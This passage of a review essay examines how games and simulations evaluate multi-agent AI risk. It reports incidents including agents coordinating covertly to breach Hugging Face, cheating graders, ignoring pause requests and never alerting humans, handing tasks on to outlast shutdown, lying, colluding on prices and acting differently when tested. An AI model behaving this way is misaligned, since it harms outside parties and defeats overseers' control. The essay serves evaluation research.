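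These groups are much like a team with no opponents, but they have no rule that tells them who knows something important. In Codenames, everyone knows that the spymaster has the secret, but here an agent had to realise that its own fact mattered. Lupu and colleagues found a related weakness in Decrypto, where most models expected an eavesdropper to know what they themselves knew. An agent that makes the same mistake with its colleagues won't share its fact. Alternatively, it may share the fact and be ignored. These explanations call for different remedies, and checking whether the decisive facts appeared in the discussion would separate them.

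Making agents more trusting could create another problem. In a related test, an agent chose between options such as travel routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, whereas Werewolf players know there is a werewolf among them. The agent could find out only by noticing contradictions between reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The liar followed a script, so the test doesn't show how the models would cope with one that tried to avoid being caught.

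### Fifteen risks in small simulations

Most of Anthropic's experiments used only its own models. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, used older models from OpenAI and Google, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They built small simulations of 15 risks, decided in advance what would count as a failure, and repeated each simulation several times. In most simulations, they also varied part of the set-up, such as the agents' incentives or who could talk to whom. The table gives some of the main results.

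| Situation | What counted as a failure | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Three sellers set prices for ten rounds | Prices rose or stayed high | 1, 0 and 3 of 5 runs, with three different prompts |
| Three workers divide up three tasks, some of them unattractive | The workers didn't cover every task | 9 of 18 runs |
| A drone tells its teammate what each location is worth | It gave false values | All 8 runs; 56.2% of values on average |
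| A group of agents assesses a false news story, and a summariser gives the verdict | The verdict was "true" | 6 of 10 runs |
| A senior doctor recommends the wrong treatment | The final plan followed the doctor | 0 of 10 runs |
| The same, but the prompt tells later agents that the doctor is highly experienced | The final plan followed the doctor | 10 of 10 runs |
| Two agents try to get a secret number past a censor | The number got through | 0 of 10 runs |

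The samples are small. Even if the prompt made no difference to the sellers, three collusive runs out of ten would all fall under the same one of the two prompts about one time in six. Huang and colleagues also define collusion as high prices that sellers maintain by responding to anyone who undercuts, but their test measures only prices. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* warns about this gap between definition and test.

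The drone experiment is the closest to a team game. Each drone's main goal was to maximise the team's score, and its secondary goal was to maximise its own. In one example, the first drone under-reported the value of the best location each round, let its teammate choose another and took the best one for itself. (The paper's table seems to swap the columns for true and reported values, so this description follows the text.) The team got the maximum of 3 points in all four rounds, with 2 for the liar and 1 for its teammate, so the team's score would never have revealed the lies. In a fixed-team game, the first drone would have had no reason to lie.

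Huang and colleagues interpret the news experiment as evidence that a summariser follows the majority, but their figures don't fit this well. In four of the six runs with a wrong verdict, more agents had correctly called the story fake than had called it true, and the summariser overruled them. It may have been swayed by the story's popularity and well-known sources. That would be a different problem, and it would remain even if more of the agents were right.

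Another simulation has no teams, but its payoffs push every agent towards the same harmful choice. Five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power, and each asks for between 2 and 8 units. If they ask for more than 20 in total, each receives

its request × (20 ÷ total requests)²

When all five ask for 4, they each get 4. If one then asks for 8, it gets about 5.6 and the others get about 2.8 each. Asking for 8 gets an agent the most power whatever the others do, but when all five ask for 8, they get only 2 each. Prompts that put the system first reduced the waste but didn't eliminate it. One would expect this from agents that still put some weight on their own results, so the remaining waste isn't strong evidence of unusual selfishness. A cap of 4 units per agent would prevent the waste.

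The doctor experiment has the most dramatic result. One remark about experience raised the number of errors from zero to ten out of ten, even though it came with a warning that experienced doctors can be wrong. But all the runs used the same patient, so they are closer to ten repetitions of one test than to ten separate tests. Tests with other patients might show that the agents follow a mistaken senior doctor only when the mistake is hard to spot.

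Huang and colleagues also tested how agents handle an unclear request. When GPT-4o received the request directly, it asked the user what they meant. The researchers then put the same model into small teams, in which one agent interpreted the request and passed instructions to the others. In all four versions, that agent guessed instead of asking. For example, it picked one of the many places named Springfield for the user's trip. The researchers ran each version only three times, but an evaluator who had tested GPT-4o alone would have expected it to ask.

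## What live multi-agent systems have done

Researchers built the workplaces and markets described so far and could reset them afterwards. Live systems contain real files and accounts, and their agents can affect people who never agreed to take part. The evidence from live systems is patchier, but it includes behaviour that no experimenter had thought to test for.

### How companies deploy agents together

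Most companies don't yet run teams of agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, draws on conversations with insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups. In mid-2026, few of these organisations had connected agents to each other on purpose. The main exception was coding, where an orchestrator agent splits up a job and starts worker agents to do the parts. Customer-service systems may pass a query from one agent to another, but often only one agent is active at a time.

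Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by who governs the agents. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents, as with a coding agent and its workers. In the second, several organisations put their agents into a shared marketplace or platform under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them.

A company can leave the first tier without noticing. Some customers now send their own agents to use services built for people, so a company with a single chatbot may be part of a multi-agent system that it only partly controls. Agents in one office can also interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

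An orchestrator and its workers resemble a team with no opponents, and their typical failure is miscoordination. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a chatbot to book a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent, which assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books business class from the wrong airport. Both agents are trying to help the same employer. In the other two tiers, agents have different principals, so conflict and collusion also become possible, but neither tier comes with an opposing team.

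### Two weeks of trying to break agents

In the February 2026 paper *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, long-term memory and control of a virtual machine. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and shared chat servers with their owners, other people and each other. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

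One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email account. It went ahead once the researcher approved, and lost access to its mail. The researcher wasn't Ash's owner and had no authority to approve damage to the owner's property. Ash had to work out whose instructions counted, which a Codenames player never has to do.

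Other agents revealed sensitive information, passed unsafe practices on to each other or reported finishing jobs they hadn't finished. Two agents correctly rejected an attempt to trick them, but their reasoning was flawed. Both relied on the same evidence of identity, which an attacker might have faked, and they treated their agreement as a second check even though a convincing fake would have fooled both.

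Shapira and colleagues present eleven case studies and say they weren't trying to estimate failure rates. They also let several people use the same agent, against the agent software's security advice. People started most of the agents' actions, so the study is better evidence about agents dealing with many people whose authority is unclear than about agents interacting only with each other.

### When a group trusts its own memory

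AI Digest's AI Village, where agents wrongly voted out GPT-5 in the saboteur game, has run for much longer. It began with four agents working two hours a day and has grown to 27 working eight hours a day, on goals such as raising money for charity. Kozobarich, an outside observer, describes the project in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

The agents had built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and they offered it to the charity Heifer International. The charity sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that their tool was useful and repeated this claim in later messages to other organisations. Eventually they told people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

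Such errors were hard to correct. The agents once spent a day looking for a document they had invented. When humans told them it didn't exist, they took the correction as gaslighting, and a later history of the Village praised them for trusting their collective experience. In the saboteur game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped log, but several agents still came to doubt it.

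In Among Us, the software settles the argument by revealing an ejected player's role. The Village had accurate records too, but they only helped if the agents trusted them more than each other's opinions. Kozobarich thinks many of these failures come from the group rather than its members. That is plausible, but the Village isn't a controlled experiment, and a single agent rereading its own notes might also have inflated the story about Heifer. Giving one agent the same email, goal and limited memory would be a useful comparison.

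### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It gave each agent its own task and intended them to work separately.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for AI developers. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the report with a colleague from Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

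Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board came from this group. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. But they believed a grader would check how they had got it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that grader. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

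The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into an account on another service and systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July after an outage, which happened to erase the agents' messages. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board.

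### A team that nobody declared

Unlike the designer of a team game, OpenAI had not named teammates or given them a shared score. Each agent had its own task, and no agent's score depended on another's success. But many of the agents shared a problem, since a general way to fool the grader would have helped them all.

The agents quickly organised themselves by creating personal mailboxes, warning each other to hold off from risky steps and letting each other veto proposals. One agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. METR saw no sign that agents tried to benefit from the group's work without contributing. Some agents still overwrote each other's work, and according to OpenAI, one ignored repeated requests to pause.

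Nearly all of these agents were copies of one model, working on similar tasks. They often understood very short messages with almost no context, and METR thinks this may be because they had so much in common. Their success is therefore closer to self-play than to cross-play, and agents from different developers might have found it harder to work together.

The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Some refused to take part, and a few interfered with the transfer of private data. One proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access but first asked the other agents for consent. It dropped the idea after another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person). More often, the group weakened such reservations. In OpenAI's account, one agent stopped because it thought an action would cause unauthorised harm, then carried on after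 another gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

No agent alerted a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no obvious way to do it, though they didn't look for one.

A benchmark that recorded only whether each agent passed would not have shown any of this. The agents entered the systems of companies that had no part in the test, so no ExploitGym score could have measured the harm to those companies.

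### Giving up a task for the group

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, in what METR calls "self-risking experiments". Agents acting as recruiters looked for colleagues with little time left and pressured the reluctant ones. One agent volunteered for a test that might crash it, and its run ended right afterwards. The other agents then warned against repeating the experiment.

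Several of these agents thought they had almost no chance of passing anyway, because they had already seen the answer and expected the grader to disqualify them. One reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero", so the sacrifice was rational. The behavior may therefore be less altruistic than it looks. i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) brought it to a wider audience in November.

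Volunteering for an experiment is much stronger evidence of altruism when the agent gives up a high chance of passing. Suppose an experiment would raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 other agents, adding three passes on average. An agent with a 5% chance of passing gives up only 0.05 of a pass, so it should volunteer if it values another agent's success at more than a sixtieth of its own. An agent with an 80% chance should volunteer only if it values another's success at more than about a quarter of its own.

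Not every agent agreed to take such risks. One agent proposed a kind of experiment but abandoned its own ambitious version minutes before finishing, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. METR also describes two reluctant agents that gave in to pressure, but it couldn't establish how either experiment ended.

i24NEWS gives three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. The agents may have learned to be agreeable, absorbed examples of self-sacrifice from human writing, or had training that rewarded a group's success. Agreeableness fits the agents that gave in to pressure better than those that volunteered. The third explanation fits OpenAI's belief that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents work together. These are still hypotheses. A controlled test could offer agents the same sacrifice while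 varying how likely they were to pass their own task and whether anyone pressed them to give it up.

### Mythos 5 on the open internet

A few weeks later, in late July, some agents at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters to find out what they could do.

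The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to the AISI statement quoted by Cyber Daily. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple. The attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026).

In the most serious case Anderson describes, Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Agents also used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, and used accounts those agents had created. Anderson considers this coordination less serious than that at OpenAI, but it is notable because the same model had nearly always made peace in Anthropic's server experiment. Readiness to cooperate, though welcome when agents are fighting over a server, is a problem when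 they are supposed to work separately.

The contact between runs also makes AISI's numbers harder to interpret. If the runs were independent, 10 out of 122 would suggest a true rate between about 5% and 14%. But if one agent leaves behind an account that another can use, one bad run can lead to others, and the real range is wider.

### How often does this happen?

The share of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face depends on which agents one counts. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then no more than 6% of the agents joined the message board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Neither attack rate measures how often agents misbehave in general, because agents usually found the board while looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI says that those using an unusually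 large amount of reasoning effort drove the incident.

Test conditions also affect these rates. OpenAI later found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could make models over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, which is a good reason not to apply the July rates to ordinary users. But a fall from one run in 100 to one in 10,000 would still leave 100 cases in a million runs, and OpenAI measured the improvement on one benchmark after it knew what to look for.

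Lists of incidents don't provide a rate either. METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says such cases came from public documents, private reports by companies and METR's own tests. Nobody knows how many runs had no incident, and a company that searches carefully and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't.

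Companies also control much of what outsiders see. OpenAI was unusually open in letting the investigators work on its premises for six days and giving them unredacted transcripts, but it set the scope of the review and could redact non-public information from the published report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the review covered only 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but METR confirms that almost all the material came from the later week. The review therefore left out the earlier behaviour in training and the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

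METR acknowledges two other weaknesses. Its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected some of their drafting decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. The model made errors, and its analysis sometimes favoured the agents.

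### Safe agents and unsafe groups

Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that safety often doesn't "compose", meaning that a group may lack a safety property that each of its members has. Suppose a company lets each of its agents spend up to $1,000 without approval. Ten agents could each obey the rule, and so pass a check on their individual spending, but together spend $10,000 on something that no manager would have approved.

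Shutting agents down can raise the same problem. The agent that started the main message board handed its findings to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. After that, shutting down the first agent wouldn't have stopped its project, no matter how willingly it accepted the shutdown.

METR thinks the group of agents also reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent probably couldn't have reached alone. However, Anthropic found that a coordinated group discovered about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents using the same amount of computation. Anderson suspects that coordination helps more in real attacks, where an attacker has to combine several discoveries and act before defenders respond.

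The argument is a convincing warning against testing agents only one at a time, but the Hugging Face case is weaker evidence that the group made its members less safe. Anderson points out that the agents who found the board were probably already misbehaving, and that OpenAI had turned off monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse cyber tasks. Contact with the group may have made each agent less safe, or it may have given agents that already wanted to cheat a better way to do it. Running the same impossible tasks with and without a way to communicate would help separate these explanations.

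Groups can also be safer than their members, as when one agent talked another out of emailing the dataset's owner. A group may therefore behave differently from its members, but evaluators can't assume it will behave worse.

Anderson suggests, more speculatively, that groups of agents that form without permission may tend to be those with ambitious goals, because an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck and look for help. The agents at OpenAI did seek each other out after getting stuck, but they never aimed at much more than passing a test, even though they broke into several companies' systems.

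Training could make either kind of failure more common. Agents that learn to follow an orchestrator may too readily obey any agent that gives orders, while agents that learn to compete may become exploitative. Anthropic traced the lies and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena partly to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. According to Anderson, the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training and some business-specific training out of Opus 4.8. However, Andon Labs still caught that model fixing prices.

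## From a game result to a claim about deployment

A game result might support any of four claims about a model: that it can behave in a certain way, that it does so more than another model, that a change in its training reduces the behaviour, or that the behaviour will occur at a certain rate in deployment. These claims need very different evidence. Much of the disagreement about games and simulations comes from people using evidence for one claim to support another.

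### Four claims and what each one needs

One well-documented run can establish that a behaviour is possible. For example, a single cartel in Vending-Bench Arena shows that a model can form cartels. The evaluator needs the full log, and has to check that the behaviour was labelled correctly and that nobody told the agent to do it.

Comparing two models takes many games with the same prompt, scaffold and partners. Suppose one model colludes in 10% of games and another in 5%. An evaluator needs about 435 games with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the number rises to about 4,700. Andon Labs' comparisons of cartel rates used at most a dozen runs per model, which is enough to detect only very large differences.

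To show that a training change reduces a behaviour, an evaluator needs two versions of a model that differ only in that change. Successive releases don't qualify, because developers change many things at once. The two versions should then play games that differ from the training examples, since a model trained not to fix the price of drinks may have learned only to avoid fixing that price. The evaluator also has to check that the new version is still competent, because an agent that negotiates badly will form fewer cartels. Finally, the evaluator has to look for related misconduct. Opus 5.5, for example, stayed out of cartels but still lied to suppliers.

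Predicting how often a behavior will occur in deployment is the hardest, because a rate measured in a game applies only where agents have similar opportunities, partners and incentives. Even then, seeing no failures in the game is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear.

### What 300 clean games rule out

Suppose an evaluator runs 300 independent games and sees no collusion. If the true rate of collusion is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

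(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The games are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 1%, or 10,000 cases in a million similar interactions. The true rate could be zero, but the games can't show that. As a rule of thumb, n clean games give an upper bound of about 3/n, so it would take about three million clean games to lower the bound to one in a million.

The calculation assumes the evaluator notices every case. If the evaluator misses half of them, which could easily happen with quiet price-matching, the bound doubles to 2%.

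The estimate also assumes that deployment resembles the game. A mismatch can bias it in either direction. If every game gave the agents a chance to collude but only one real interaction in 50 does, the upper bound falls from 10,000 cases per million to 200. If real agents have a private channel that the agents in the game lacked, the games give no bound on what they will do with it.

### Why 300 games can count as ten

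Games between copies of one model are rarely independent in the way the calculation requires. The copies share weights, and evaluators usually give them the same prompt and scaffold. Suppose the 300 games are 30 repeats of each of ten scenarios. The repeats show how much the model's choices vary within those scenarios, but not how it would behave in an eleventh. If it always does the same thing in a given scenario, the evaluator has only ten independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%.

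Most models will be somewhere in between. Statisticians describe how similar the results from one scenario are with a correlation, ρ, and adjust the number of games accordingly:

effective number of games = 300 ÷ (1 + 29ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the 300 games give about as much information as 31 independent games, and the bound is about 9%. We can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because all the results are the same. Adding new scenarios is therefore usually better than adding repeats.

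Testing a model against copies of itself also leaves some situations untested. If a model would join a cartel but never proposes one, no cartel will form in 300 games against itself, but the model will join one the first time another partner proposes it.

Counting agents instead of games makes the problem worse. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, had groups of eight copies of an LLM agent discuss how to divide a public budget for 30 rounds. Before and after, each copy answered ten personality questions unrelated to the budget. Their answers changed by about 0.18 points more per personality trait than those of copies that read the same briefings but had no discussion. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a group of agents that have interacted counts as one observation, whatever its size.

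That is good advice, but the experiment supports it less directly than the title suggests. In a control condition, each copy wrote a similar amount on its own, and this produced about three-quarters of the extra change. The remaining quarter could be due to chance. Also, eight agents could all change and still be independent. A simpler reason to count the group as one is that every message an agent sends becomes part of another agent's input.

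### The same payoffs in different words

If a model's choices depend on the payoffs, those choices shouldn't change much when only the presentation changes. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,535 high-stakes scenarios on subjects such as military escalation and medical malpractice. Each scenario has the structure of a two-player game with two options per player, such as the prisoner's dilemma or chicken. Fifteen models played against copies of themselves without communicating.

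In 61% of cases, the pairs reached the outcome that was best for the two players combined. Both players cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 77% of the games of chicken. These figures are for pairs, so the other 39% isn't the share of individual choices that were harmful. For example, if two copies each cooperate 69% of the time, independently, both will cooperate in only about 47% of games.

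Repeating the test barely changed the results, but changing the presentation did.

| Change to the test | Result |
|---|---|
| Run a sample of 278 scenarios five times | The average score varied by 1.6 points |
| Add the payoffs as numbers to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories | The best joint outcome became 10.6 points less common |
| Remove the story from the prisoner's dilemma and show only payoffs | About 91% of games ended in mutual defection |
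| List the options in random order in games where players must match | Successful matches fell by 10.5 points |
| Pair each model with other models instead of copies | The average score fell by 6 points |

Some models, including the GPT-5 family, lost 15 to 30 points when numbers were added, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet hardly changed. An evaluator could therefore change the ranking of two models just by printing the payoffs.

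However, adding numbers may change more than the wording. A model given only a story about military escalation has to estimate how bad each outcome would be, and its estimate may be much worse than the payoffs imply. Adding the numbers corrects that estimate. Reordering the options is a cleaner test because it leaves the stakes unchanged, and the more advanced models lost only 3 to 6 points from it.

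Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. Two copies of GPT-5.2, given the same strategic persona, played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated 98.2% of the time when the prompt described the persona plainly, but only 23.0% when it used a more descriptive style. Against scripted opponents, the same rewording changed cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points. The copies' reactions to each other apparently amplified the effect, although for DeepSeek-V3.2 the effect was smaller against a copy than against scripted opponents.

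Whether the two descriptions mean the same thing is debatable, but either way, 30 runs with one prompt would have given a precise but misleading answer about how cooperative GPT-5.2 is. Ye and colleagues recommend limiting each claim to the range of conditions researchers have checked. For a comparison between models, this means testing several wordings and reporting how often the ranking changes.

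*GT-HarmBench* also shows how an average score can mislead evaluators about whether a safety measure works. Cobben and colleagues tested five possible remedies by describing them in the prompts, including non-binding messages, contracts and a trusted mediator. All five raised the average score, and the mediator raised it by 31 points. But in the game of chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts, because models that expected the other side to swerve often went straight. A training change could also raise the average while making results worse in one type of game, so evaluators should report its effect on each type.

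### When the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness may partly explain the effect of wording. A bare table of payoffs looks like an exercise from a game theory course, where the standard answer to a prisoner's dilemma played once is to defect. A model could give that answer in an exercise and still behave differently in a real dispute.

A model that recognises a test can make the result misleading in either direction. It may behave better than it otherwise would, so that the test understates the risk. It may also take harm less seriously, as some models did in Vending-Bench when they reasoned that the customers weren't real, so that the test overstates the risk. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. It will misbehave in 1% of tests and, if it never mistakes real work for a test, in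 5% of real interactions. Running more games would not correct this error, because it would only make the estimate of the 1% rate more precise.

The problem can also arise in long simulations. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a web page about a simulated town run by AI agents, reports that agents became aware of the simulation's limits. One agent, Mira, began testing whether its billboard posts could influence the humans watching. An agent may behave differently when it knows it has an audience.

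An evaluator could measure separately whether a model recognises a test and whether that changes its behaviour. This is better than searching agents' reasoning for remarks about being tested, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down. To measure recognition, the evaluator could mix records of games with records of real work and see how well the model tells them apart. To measure the effect, the evaluator could give the model the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, such as round numbers and invented company names, and compare what it does. If its behaviour doesn't change, those signs probably don't matter, though others still might.

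### The dispute over five simulated worlds

Emergence AI ran five copies of its town, each with ten agents, for up to 15 days. The roles and rules were the same in every copy, but the models differed. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents had tools for stealing, punching and setting fire to buildings. They also needed to earn energy to survive.

| Model | Crimes | Agents left after 15 days |
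|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all gone in about four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all gone within seven days) |
| A mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

These are the company's figures. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the research paper on the same study, reports 237 crimes in the mixed world.

The company argues that ordinary tests, like exams, are too short to reveal changes that build up over weeks. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the makers think their simulation is the best way to learn how AI can behave in the real world. Akkil says in Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crimes spread in the same way. If so, a company that tests an agent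 alone can't infer how the agent will behave among other companies' agents.

In *Огонь, кражи и насилие*, a Russian news report on the study, Сатаров (2026) writes that other experts warned against treating the results as a forecast. They accepted that such simulations help find possible failures, but said that conclusions require repeatable experiments and an explanation of why behaviour changed.

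Akkil and colleagues concede much of this. They ran each world several times and say the broad pattern was consistent, but their figures come from one run per world. They make no statistical claims about which model is better and present their observations as illustrations. The web page includes a similar caveat but goes further elsewhere, claiming that safety is a property of the whole group of agents and that peaceful Claude agents picked up coercive tactics from the others. It also concludes that future AI systems will need formally verified safety designs. As Verdict notes, Emergence builds agents for businesses, so it has a commercial interest in how companies design these systems.

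The evidence that Claude agents picked up bad habits is thin. The two Claude agents in the mixed world committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. Grok's behaviour changed much more, and for the better, with crimes falling from 4.6% of its actions among its own copies to 0.4% in the mixed world. This fits the idea that agents influence each other, but each world was run only once. Agents running the same model also differed a lot. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed world committed 216 of the 237 crimes, while the third committed three.

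The crime totals are also misleading because the worlds lasted different lengths of time. Gemini's total is nearly four times Grok's, but both worlds had about 4.6 crimes per agent per day, counting all ten Grok agents as active for four days. GPT-5-mini's total of two crimes isn't evidence of good character either, because its agents failed at the basic task of staying alive.

The study firmly supports only the first of the four claims, that agents built on these models can break explicit rules when they have the tools to do so. That is useful to know, and the critics don't seem to deny it. The differences between models are large enough to justify a proper comparison. The study says nothing about how often a business agent will steal, and its models were mostly cheap versions that are now outdated. An AI-generated entry in an OECD monitor, OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion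 in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), shows how easily the claims blur. It lists the experiment under AI incidents and hazards, although no real building burned. (The monitor's notice says that its contents don't represent the OECD's official views.)

A stronger experiment would run dozens of worlds and assign agents to different groups at random. This would show whether a Claude agent commits more crimes when it has Gemini neighbours. The experiment could also replace the ready-made crime tools with ordinary ones that agents could misuse, because agents given a tool that exists only for arson may infer that arson is part of the game.

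### Checking what a score measures

Emergence World also illustrates why construct validity matters. Its public-order score counts only punches, thefts and arson, and the Claude world scored perfectly. But that world also had the most confirmed lies. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which its agents told others that they had run out of credits and needed one to survive, while the ledger showed that they still had some. There were three such cases in the Gemini world and four in the short-lived Grok world. An evaluator who used the public-order score as a general safety score would have missed these lies.

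A model flagged 81 cases of possible deception across the five worlds. Akkil and colleagues compared them with the ledger and other records and confirmed 39. Another 11 were part of experiments that the agents had openly declared, 14 weren't deception, and 17 were impossible to check. Some of the false alarms were true reports of theft or arson, so without this check, an agent that reported a crime could have received a worse honesty score.

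*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) lists three wider objections to simulated societies: they may not match human behaviour, small changes in presentation can alter the results, and models may be repeating experiments they have read about. The first matters less for safety tests, because safety evaluators want to know how the agents themselves behave. The other two apply in full. For example, an agent that cooperates because it recognises a famous experiment may not cooperate in an unfamiliar situation.

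One way to check a score is to see whether it agrees with other measures of the same quality and differs from measures of other qualities. *GT-HarmBench* provides a little evidence of both kinds. Models that defected in the prisoner's dilemma had some tendency to defect in chicken too, and Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between general capability and the overall score. The benchmark therefore seems to measure something besides capability. Finding out whether it measures how cooperative a model would be at work requires evidence from actual work.

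### Which way the mismatches point

The table shows the main differences between a typical fixed-team game and deployment. "Understates" means the game would probably make deployment look safer than it is. The last column lists studies relevant to each difference.

| Property | Typical team game | Deployment | Likely effect on the risk estimate | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | The rules announce the teams | Agents may have to work out who is on their side, or form groups without permission | Understates | METR's Hugging Face investigation |
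| Goals | Teammates want the same thing and opponents want the opposite | Most parties have some interests in common | Overstates hostility to rivals; understates collusion with them and conflict with colleagues | Anthropic's server and market experiments |
| Rules | Software blocks or punishes illegal moves | Many rules depend on the agent choosing to follow them | Understates | *MINDGAMES*; Shapira and colleagues |
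| Permitted deception | Lying is often a legitimate way to win | People usually expect honesty | Overstates | Fauchard and colleagues; O'Neill and colleagues |
| Horizon | Short, with a clear end | Long, often with no known end | Overstates last-minute betrayal; understates errors that build up | Andon Labs; Kozobarich |
| Outsiders | Nobody outside the game can lose | Customers, suppliers and the public can | Understates | Andon Labs |
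| Human principals | Agents play for themselves or their team | Agents act for people whose wishes they may misjudge, but who can also step in | Usually understates | Anthropic's server experiment |
| Number of agents | Usually two to ten | Possibly thousands | Understates failures that many agents share | Anthropic's job-queue experiment |
| Variety of agents | Often copies of one model | Agents from many developers | Understates miscoordination; may overstate collusion | Mirakhor's Hanabi tests; Keppo and colleagues |

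More rows are marked "understates" than "overstates", but games don't necessarily understate risk overall, because one large effect could outweigh several small ones. In a hidden-role game, for example, permission to lie probably matters more than everything else in the table. Deployment also has protections that games usually lack, such as spending limits, staff who review unusual requests and the threat of legal action.

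The table is more useful for planning the next test. An evaluator can change one property at a time, for instance by adding customers to a team game or removing the software's checks on illegal moves, and measure how much the results change. If adding customers makes no difference but removing the checks doubles the rate of misconduct, the mismatch in checks deserves more attention.

### A study of whether games predict behaviour in use

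The most direct way to find out whether game scores predict behaviour in deployment is to record predictions and check them later. The study could work as follows:

1. Before each model's release, an outside evaluator runs it through a fixed set of games. The set includes games with chosen alliances and a market with customers as well as fixed-team games. Each game uses several wordings and partners from several developers.
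2. The evaluator deposits the scores and predictions with a third party. Developers don't see the games, so they can't train models on them.
3. The study defines the behaviour to measure in advance, such as the rate at which purchasing agents lie to suppliers. It also defines what counts as an opportunity, so that busy agents don't look worse than idle ones.
4. For six months after release, auditors who don't know the scores review random samples of logs from similar jobs.
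5. The researchers compare the scores with the audited rates across models.

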